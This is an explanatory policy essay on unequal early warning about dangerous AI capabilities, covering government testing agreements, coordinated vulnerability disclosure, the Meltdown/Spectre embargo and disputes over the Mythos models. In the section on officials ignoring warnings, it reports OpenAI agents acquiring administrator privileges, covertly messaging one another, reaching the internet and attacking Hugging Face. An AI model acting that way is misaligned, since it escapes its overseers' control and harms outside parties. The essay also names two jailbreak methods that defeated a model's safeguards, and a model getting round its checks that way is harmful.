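# Unequal AI Warning Times for Government Testers, Partners and the Public

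## Who sees a new AI model early, and what counts as a warning

Warning time is the interval between learning that a new AI model can do something dangerous and facing the consequences. Some people get much more of it than others. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seldom release a model to the public as soon as they finish training it. Employees use it first. Government testers, hired specialists and chosen business partners often come next, and everyone else waits for the release, or at least for an announcement. If the model is good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software, a small group may know this weeks before most of the hospitals, banks and households that run the software do.

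Early observers are people outside the developer who have access to a model before its release or have been briefed on what it can do. Most of them must keep what they learn confidential, so people disagree about whether their knowledge can serve as a warning. The disagreement became practical in 2026, after the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models prompted the US government to consider reviewing models before release.

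### From training to release

Developers normally begin using a finished model through internal deployment, which means that their own staff and systems use it before any release, or without one. During limited internal use at OpenAI, a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then partly restored access. The public learned of this afterwards, when OpenAI described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* in July 2026. That October, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Outsiders who first get access to a model at the testing stage may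 therefore learn of these risks late.

Outside testing usually comes next. It requires pre-deployment access, which is permission to test or use a model before its general release. Government institutes can offer staff with security clearances, who know what a hostile state or a weapons programme would find useful. Developers also hire red-teamers, who attack the model by talking it past its safeguards or by using it as a criminal would. Independent evaluators measure what the model can do, and outsiders tend to trust their judgment more than a company's assessment of its own work. Developers draw on all these findings when deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for its risk assessments, alongside model tests and outside research. The company uses these sources to estimate how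 likely and severe the harm might be from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from cyber offence and from loss of control.

Commercial partners get early access for other reasons. Cloud companies rent out the computers that models run on, so they have to install a model and reserve capacity for it before release day. Selected customers try the model on real work and tell the developer where it falls short. If the model is good at hacking, the developer may also give it to trusted partners, which are organisations that receive it before general release to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

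The stages overlap, and their order varies. Testers may work on an unfinished version while staff are already using it, and a developer may give partners a model that it never releases to the public. What people learn about a model also depends on why they have access to it. A government tester may have a version with weakened safeguards. Engineers at a cloud company may have the complete model on their machines but no reason to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make nerve agents.

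### How governments got in

Until late 2023, companies decided whether their own models were safe enough to release. That began to change on 2 November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, backed testing for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed UK AISI, whose first goal was to be ready for the models due in 2024.

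Each government intended to ensure that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country, and to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed when it could do so safely. Most of the leading developers are American, so most of this work would fall to the US government, and other governments would depend on its goodwill or on their own deals with the companies.

The US government gets early access to models through written agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarizes the terms. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work closely with its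 British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not name anyone else who would be told about a danger.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. CAISI continued testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that developers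 also supplied versions with reduced safeguards and that the new agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

Participation was voluntary, and the companies had their own reasons for taking part. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) pointed out that a company which lets testers in also helps to define what "safe" means. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility while stimulating demand for security products. The article also noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and had just lost a director after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. These are fair grounds for doubting CAISI's independence, but they count for less against its findings, since the same article reports that its earlier work with Anthropic exposed two weaknesses,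 which the company fixed. A user could get round safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text.

The terms of access changed several times in 2026. Executive Order 14409 set out a review window for models with strong cyber capabilities. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing those capabilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In October the administration dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph story. An executive order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*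 page. CAISI, the American unit, was renamed again as a result, after most of the year's disputes had taken place, and became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### What makes a message a warning

A tester who finds something alarming has not yet warned anybody. Intelligence agencies have long experience of this gap between discovery and warning. Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, treated it as an axiom in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a warning is useless while it stays in an analyst's head or inside the intelligence services. It has to reach the person who can decide, and that person must recognise it as a warning and trust the source enough to act on it.

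Grabo also distinguished tactical warning, which comes when an attack is under way or too close to call off, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. Grabo thought an agency that gave no warning until the last minute had failed. By that standard, a software maker that learns of a new hacking capability on the day attackers can use it has had tactical warning at best.

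Later writers in the field have kept the axiom and made it stricter. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed the main documents on warning and concluded that a warning must be timely, explicit and persuasive, and that the sender must aim it at the person or office with the authority to act. It is not enough to hope that a decision-maker "gets the message" from a general product. On timeliness, Proctor quotes John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Proctor's test is demanding for AI developers. A system card, the report in which a developer sets out a model's capabilities, tests and risks, can contain every relevant fact, but a hospital's head of security may never open it.

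Few warnings go directly from the person who finds a problem to the person in charge. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes how, in the US system, people in several roles see information before it reaches a policymaker who can act on it, and how errors can enter at many of those points. An AI finding may follow a similar path, from tester to developer, then perhaps to a ministry, then to the firm whose software has the flaw.

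Disaster planners approach the subject from the side of the people in danger. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines an early warning system, in UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), as one that lets individuals, communities, governments, businesses and others act in time to reduce the risk. It has four elements:

- knowledge of the risk, from data and assessments
- detection, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard
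- dissemination, by an official source, of warnings that people can act on
- preparedness to respond

If one element of an early warning system fails, the whole system may fail. Testing institutes mostly supply detection and some knowledge of the risk, while dissemination and preparedness lie largely with others. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* describes a UN programme that aims to extend early warnings to everyone. The programme assigns dissemination to the International Telecommunication Union and preparedness to the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation.

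Both traditions require that a warning reach someone who can act on it, but they differ on who that should be. For Proctor, it is an official with authority, while for UNDRR it is anyone in the path of the hazard. One reason for the difference is that a public warning may inform an enemy, which is not a concern with floods. A warning about an AI model's skill at breaking into servers has features of both cases, because the people who need to repair the servers are numerous and scattered, like the residents of a flood plain, but some of the others who read it will be attackers.

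A confidential warning goes only to chosen recipients, who may not pass it on freely, while anyone at risk can read and act on a public warning. Whether a confidential warning is enough depends partly on who can remove the danger. When CAISI found that swapped characters defeated Anthropic's safeguards, the company could repair its own model, and a private report to the company met all of Grabo's conditions, but the same report would have done little for the owner of a vulnerable server.

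### Lead time and usable margin

How far ahead an early observer is, and whether being ahead helps anyone, are separate quantities. Lead time measures the head start:

Lead time = public date − observer's date

The observer's date is the day the observer first knows of the capability. The public date is the day the public learns of it, which may be the day of release or of an earlier announcement. The date a tester receives a model often has to stand in for the observer's date. This slightly overstates the tester's warning time, because testers need time to learn what a model can do.

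Usable margin measures what remains once people have done everything that a warning requires:

Usable margin = (danger date − observer's date) − (analysis + clearance + response)

Analysis is the time the observer needs to establish what the model can do. Clearance is the time needed to get permission to share the finding, and response is the time recipients need to protect themselves. The danger date is the first day somebody, or the model itself, can do the harm. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If recipients can start protecting themselves before the analysis is complete, the margin is larger.

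In an invented example, a tester learns on day 0 that a new model can break into a common type of server. The public finds out when the developer releases the model on day 30, so the lead time is 30 days. Analysis takes 14 days, clearance 10 and repair of the servers 60, for a total of 84 days. If attackers can use the capability from the day of release, the margin is 30 − 84 = −54 days, which means the repairs finish 54 days too late. If attackers need another 180 days, the danger date is day 210 and the margin is plus 126 days, although the lead time is still 30 days.

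Suppose another owner of the same servers hears nothing until day 30. This owner needs no clearance but still takes 14 days to understand the problem and 60 to fix it, finishing on day 104. The owner warned 30 days earlier finishes on day 84, only 20 days sooner, because clearance took ten days. If clearance had taken 30 days, both would have finished on the same day.

The danger date is the hardest to estimate. It can fall before release, since an agent that escapes from a test can do harm before its developer has announced anything. According to Stanciuc, the August framework came only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Grabo considered the timing of an attack one of the hardest things to predict, even with good intelligence. Proctor advises against defining warning by fixed periods such as "six months to two years", because what counts as timely depends on how fast the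 threat develops and when the people responsible can still make a decision. Grabo gives the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a case where no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome.

Observers can warn earlier by cutting the analysis short and speaking on weaker evidence, and sometimes they should. Grabo thought that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. But when early warnings seem to come to nothing, people trust later ones less. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The warnings that reached the Dutch and the French had been correct when their sources gave them, but each postponement made the next warning harder to believe. When Germany attacked on 10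 May 1940, neither country had put its forces on alert.

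## The case for warning only those who can act

One view is that a warning about a dangerous AI capability should go first to the people who can reduce the danger, and to everyone else only after they have done so. Developers who brief selected organisations before a release work roughly this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and policy chief, said it would go to "a subset of some of the world's most important companies and organizations", which would use it to look for weaknesses, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

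US intelligence officials want to be among the recipients. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes and hacks foreign networks for the US government, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In May, Representative Jim Himes told an audience it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026).

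### Four arguments for confidentiality

Publishing a dangerous capability tells attackers where to look. Intel made this argument to Congress in 2018, after keeping quiet for months about Meltdown and Spectre, a group of flaws in nearly every modern processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that the company thought publicity would have helped attackers write programs to exploit the flaws, perhaps before the patches were finished. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports that Kees Cook, a Google engineer who knew of the flaws early, said that merely mentioning "speculative execution", the processor feature at fault, more or less gave the secret away. Once the flaws were public, other researchers searched the same area and by November had found seven more attacks, as Schneier had expected (*More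 Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, 2018). Their published work helped defenders too, but criminals and spies can also read it.

An AI model can find large numbers of security flaws, some of them in systems where publishing the flaws would be reckless. In June 2026, a US official said one of Anthropic's models had found flaws in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

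Supporters of confidentiality also point out that a few organisations control most of the systems that need repair. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the partners' systems as a very large portion of the world's shared "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get in. When Microsoft repairs Windows, its customers only have to install the update. A household cannot write that update however early it hears about the flaw, so supporters argue that an early public warning would worry people without making them safer.

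The argument about access is that US developers hand over their models voluntarily, and a company that expects its model's worst behaviour to be made public may give testers a weaker version, or nothing. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), therefore offers developers confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property protection. In return, the government can have a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for new models, so officials have to make the arrangement attractive.

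The evidence for this argument is thin. The terms of the order show that officials expected companies to want secrecy, but not that companies would have refused access without it. CAISI signed agreements with three developers in May. News came in June that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. So the companies were apparently willing to work with a tester that published at least some of its findings.

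Finally, an unconfirmed alarm can cause harmful overreaction, and a false one makes people slower to believe the next. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, said that whenever Anthropic frightens people, you have to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine", although he thought the company's warning about Mythos was mostly real. A confidential warning lets a few experts check the finding first. It can also go out on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm when few people act on it. The warning that Grabo wished analysts had given before Pearl Harbor would have gone to commanders rather than the whole country.

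### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The software industry has followed similar reasoning for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. The public hears of the flaw only after that, ideally when the patch is released. By convention, the researcher publishes after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The deadline pressures vendors, who might otherwise leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed.

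Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps vendors and researchers coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. In July 2018 he told a Senate committee that announcing a problem without offering a defence gives adversaries an advantage. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) describes coordination as largely solved when it involves one researcher and one vendor, but unsolved when many vendors must act together. Those who can remove the flaw at its source should hear first, followed by the companies that build on their products. In rare cases, large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure should also hear before the public.

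Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, and none by the US government's cyber response teams.

### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre tested this process on a much larger group of companies than usual. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and does the work in advance. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, which an attacker can use to work out other people's passwords and secrets. The danger was greatest in the cloud, where unrelated customers share the same machine.

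Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for security flaws, was among several researchers who found the problem independently. They reported it to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers controlled the embargo and decided who else would hear, according to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), an account of a panel with insiders from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat. They planned to go public on 9 January 2018. On 2 January a news site reported the flaws, and the companies had to confirm them the next day, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Measured to 3 January, the lead times ranged from seven months to nothing:

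| Who heard | When | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 | 216 days | TechTarget |
| Google's incident response team | mid-July | about 170 days | TechTarget |
| Linux kernel maintainers | around late October | about 70 days | Edge |
| A group of computer makers | 29 November | 35 days | The Register |
| Red Hat | end of November | about 35 days | TechTarget |
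| BSD operating system developers | around 23 December | about 11 days | Edge |
| Joyent, a smaller cloud company | when the news broke | none | The Register |

Some delays were accidental. Google's response team lost 45 days because the chipmakers assumed that Horn had already told his own company. Nobody brought in browser makers until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could work through a browser. Rivals were also wary of talking to one another until a meeting in early November. Eric Doerr of Microsoft recalled that they began to cooperate properly after that meeting.

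By then, outsiders were beginning to uncover the secret. According to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, researchers at Graz University of Technology, who were not part of the embargo, finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel. They waited nine days for an answer. One of the discoverers, writing on the blog cyber.wtf (2018), thought that several teams had found the flaws at about the same time because years of published research had laid the groundwork. Outsiders also noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, was accepting changes that slowed the system down, though he normally blocks such changes.

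The US government's main cyber response teams did not learn of the flaws until 3 January, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. IBM and Arm later said that they had told the government earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), so the news may have reached some other office. Intel gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. It told The Register that it had meant to brief the government before 9 January but the flaws leaked first, and it told Congress that it saw no need to inform the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws, according to The Gazette. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualifying governments five days' notice of such disclosures, but that notice would have come a day too late because the flaws leaked six days early.

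Meanwhile, Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei had all heard in advance. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, considered it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew too, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless".

The large cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon used their early warning to protect their cloud customers before the details came out. Smaller competitors, including DigitalOcean, Linode, OVH and Scaleway, started when the news broke and pooled what they could learn in a shared chat channel, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. DigitalOcean finished its repairs on 17 April, 104 days after the disclosure (Feinblum, 2018, *A Message About Intel Security Findings*). Bryan Cantrill, Joyent's chief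 technology officer, said, "Other folks had a six-month head start."

Many of the patches were poor, even after seven months. Intel's patches made some machines unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take full control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it repaired. Manion blamed the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, the lack of lead time. Software could reduce most of the danger but not eliminate it, and a full fix required new processors.

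Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", though he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and told too few people. That seems right. Cook asked the panel to imagine the secret getting out in July, when any fix was still months away. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the same panel, replied in effect that foreign governments had probably known all along, so the companies might as well have worked in the open. But an open process would also have informed criminals, who lack foreign governments' access to corporate email.

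The Meltdown and Spectre embargo gives less support to keeping the list of people warned short, because people who cannot write a patch can still protect themselves. Intel argued that early notice to infrastructure operators would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. But Katie McLaughlin's company, a small cloud provider, switched its customers' sites to read-only when the news broke and kept them running. Hospitals and factories need more notice than most because they have to test a patch at length before they can trust it.

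Surprise also led to the kind of overreaction that secrecy is supposed to prevent. US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that advises the public on such flaws, first recommended replacing the affected processors. Schneier, in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, called this ridiculous because there were no safe replacements to buy. US-CERT soon changed its advice to installing the patches, which it might have recommended from the start if someone had told it about the flaws in December.

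### What bank supervision adds

Bank supervisors also work largely in private. American examiners inspect a bank's books, grade its condition and tell its managers what to fix, and the bank is not allowed to publish the grade. Secrecy encourages managers to be frank. It also avoids starting a run, in which depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so bring it down. Both reasons apply to AI testing, the first corresponding to the argument about access and the second to the argument about overreaction.

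The comparison with bank supervision is weak because bank examiners have more formal power than AI testers. A bank examiner can demand records and order changes, and deposit insurance protects most customers who never hear of the problem. Under Executive Order 14409, testers see what developers choose to show them, and the owner of a hacked server has no equivalent public insurance. Officials may have more influence in practice. On 6 December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported a secret effort by the agency and likened it in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime". Public law sets out what a bank supervisor may do, but the White House cyber office has declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

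### A capability without a patch

Meltdown and Spectre were defects in particular companies' products, but a model's general skill at hacking is not a defect in any product. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Whoever maintains the software can repair each flaw, but repairs don't remove the ability to find more. If the people who can act are those with something to fix, they now include almost everyone who maintains software.

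It is also unclear when such an embargo should end. A software embargo ends when the patch is ready, but the deadline for a general capability depends on how soon competitors develop it. Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months of April 2026 and, a year to 18 months after that, Chinese developers to offer models that anyone could download and run. By August, several developers had models with similar capabilities, Defense One reported.

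Some recipients also have mixed motives, since an agency that wants to keep using a flaw has a reason to leave it unfixed. Manion suggested that vendors might inform governments they trust to use the information only for defence. The NSA has used Mythos to test the protection of US military networks, but also to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

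Defenders of confidentiality can reasonably reply that a hacking model does damage by exploiting particular flaws, which owners can repair one at a time. Developers can disclose a model's capabilities while keeping the flaws secret. Anthropic announced in April what Mythos Preview could do, but for many unrepaired flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. A developer can hold back the model while owners make repairs, whereas Intel had already sold its chips. The list of recipients can also grow. The executive order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, and for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to advanced models where appropriate.

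This reply is strongest when the people repairing flaws can keep up, but Anthropic acknowledged in May that checking and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. It is also a much better reason for keeping individual flaws secret than for keeping a model's capabilities secret. Partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, while other software owners did not know they needed to hurry.

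Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expects the same problem in other fields where AI can help both attackers and defenders. The four arguments do not apply equally to chemical weapons. The case for keeping a recipe secret is even stronger than for a software flaw, but no vendor can fix the human body's vulnerability to a chemical, so there may be no small group of people who can remove the danger while everyone else waits.

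## The case that a warning must be public

The opposite view is that a warning has failed if people in danger cannot read it. Few who hold this view want developers to publish everything. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, wants companies to publish policies on how they will disclose dangerous capabilities, even for models they have not released. METR also accepts, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), that transparency sometimes weakens security. The arguments for publicity come from people who otherwise agree on little. Some argue for publishing test results, and others for publishing the government's rules.

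### People on nobody's list

The sender of a confidential warning has to know whom to send it to, but nobody has a list of everyone who runs a given piece of software. A volunteer who maintains a small program may not know which hospitals depend on it, and the hospitals may not know they use it. A public warning can reach them without anyone identifying them first.

Small banks are easier to identify, but most of them were not on the list for Mythos Preview either. Xie wrote in *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners do not come close to representing the financial system. Community banks, credit unions and payment processors run much of the same software as the partners, so they face the same attacks without the same help. They also have fewer people to respond. Dortch (2026) pointed out in *Community Bank AI Security Readiness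 Guide* that community banks lack the developers and software teams of large banks. ICBA, the American trade association for community banks, took their concerns to companies in the programme.

Some of the people left out know things the partners don't. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) makes this point about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, so Mythos Preview was probably weaker on these specialised systems. An attacker who knows the systems well could make up for that weakness, but Anthropic's engineers don't know them well enough to check them. If the company misses a flaw in a hospital's software, "the cost will be borne by people who never had a say."

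These complaints are partly an argument for a longer list. Xie, whose company DataVisor sells fraud-detection software, wants newly found flaws to reach small banks through FS-ISAC, a body in which financial firms share information about threats. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *'Knock on wood': Are banks doing enough to cope with Mythos?* said that banks outside the programme could have their suppliers send them early alerts as well as patches. Both channels could spread a confidential warning widely, but only to organisations that have joined such a body or signed a contract with a supplier, and volunteer maintainers have usually done neither.

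### Checking a secret finding

Outsiders who hear that a model is dangerous but cannot see the evidence have to trust the developer or the government. Schneier on Security compares Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to a highlight reel. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but not how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. A hospital would prepare differently for a model that produces working attacks than for one that produces mostly false leads for experts to sort through.

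Publishing a summary may not be enough. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's biological test results for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. The 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* raised a similar issue with an evaluation group's description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude. The description left out the transcripts and details of the agents tested, and the essay argued that the group should eventually share much more.

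Published tests also help people who have no stake in the model being tested. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this argument in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, after CAISI was told to stop publishing its reports. He wrote that open findings benefit future researchers and "the entire research ecosystem" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Companies and outside evaluators can build on CAISI's tests when they design their own. Budd also mentioned CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

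Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the civilian testers at CAISI, not be replaced by them. He asked the White House to allow publication only "to the extent possible". His best example, DeepSeek, is an easy case. Anyone can download its models, so keeping quiet about their weaknesses would mostly protect DeepSeek, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might show foreign spies what was worth stealing.

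A finding that outsiders cannot check may also lead officials to overreact. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators recounted this in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wrote that, by later accounts, the concern was a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get around a model's safeguards. The department took 18 days to lift the restrictions fully. The senators asked how officials would in future distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and they requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

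The department may have known something that justified the order. Outside researchers could not have determined whether it did without the evidence, but if they had seen it, they might have shortened the shutdown.

### Officials who can ignore a warning

An official who is warned privately can fail to act without anyone else knowing. A public warning at least lets other people ask what the official did. In a letter of 3 June, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about his response to Mythos. Bessent had called in the heads of big banks to discuss the danger and had asked Anthropic for access to the model. But according to Warren, he and the banking agencies kept to their plan to loosen supervision. Under one proposed rule, examiners could act on a weakness in a bank's cyber defences only if it was "likely" to do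 the bank material financial harm. Warren objected that this is hard to show for a flaw that has been found but not yet exploited.

Warren could ask these questions because Anthropic had announced the model in April. But the announcement had not changed the policy either, so her letter is better evidence that publicity exposes inaction than that it prompts action.

Companies can ignore warnings too. On 4 July, a service outage alerted OpenAI that its AI agents had gained administrator privileges on an internal system, according to the Center for AI Safety. The company revoked the privileges, repaired the system and kept training the models. Days later the agents found a new way to message one another. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Once the attack was public, members of Congress demanded explanations and introduced a bill that would require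 developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI tightened its security and slowed its research. It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response was due to publicity, since an attack on another company might have led it to act anyway. But in early July, only the people inside the company who knew about the incident could have argued for stopping.

### Planning on old information

Most people judge AI by the models they can use. If companies haven't released their best models, voters, legislators and forecasters have an outdated picture of what AI can do. *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives two examples. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1 secret for ten months, though o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas. Redwood Research thought this problem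 had since shrunk, because competition was making companies release models soon after testing them.

In 2026 the gap grew again, at least for the models that were best at hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites Mythos, which Anthropic had by then held back for more than four months, and government restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. The essay warns that well-meant delays can do harm by widening the gap between the AI that companies use and the AI that the public knows. It tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Releasing a model is a drastic way to warn people, because it also gives attackers the tool. Publishing a description of the model would correct most of a forecaster's errors at less risk.

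The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It argues that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of such a system and would help concentrate power.

Legislators also have deadlines. The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) sued four agencies for records of the White House testing framework, arguing that the records' value is "measured in weeks". Congress had to decide, possibly by 30 September, whether to renew legal protections that the government said one of its programmes required. Records that arrived after the vote would be too late to inform it. The Information reported that the group reached an agreement over the records in September, but the White House still withheld key documents.

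The five senators argued that if Washington can suspend a model without notice under unpublished standards, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and allied governments "will plan around that uncertainty." They feared that some would choose Chinese models instead.

### Knowing that others know

Some precautions work only if several organisations take them together. Suppose two hospitals share a records system, and both receive a confidential warning that a new model can break into it. Disconnecting it and switching to paper would be safe if both hospitals did so on the same day, but dangerous for patients if only one did. Neither is allowed to mention the warning, so neither knows that the other has been warned, and both wait.

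Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement comes close to creating common knowledge, but identical private letters do not, because each recipient has to guess what the others know.

Something like this happened with Meltdown and Spectre, when smaller cloud companies could not pool what they knew until the news broke. But the large companies inside the embargo began to cooperate after a private meeting. If the two hospitals could talk to each other, they would not need to tell the whole country. So the argument is strongest against agreements that stop recipients from discussing a warning among themselves, and against secrecy when nobody can bring together everyone who has to act.

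### Unpublished rules and fair competition

The White House showed its testing framework to invited companies in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies, researchers and allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked. In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 groups from left and right asked the president to release it. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They conceded that the government might have good reason to withhold some parts.

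A company that has not seen the rules cannot prepare for them. Semafor reported industry concern that such companies might stay out of the voluntary review because they knew too little about it. The framework also appeared at first to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported fears among developers of these models that customers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved".

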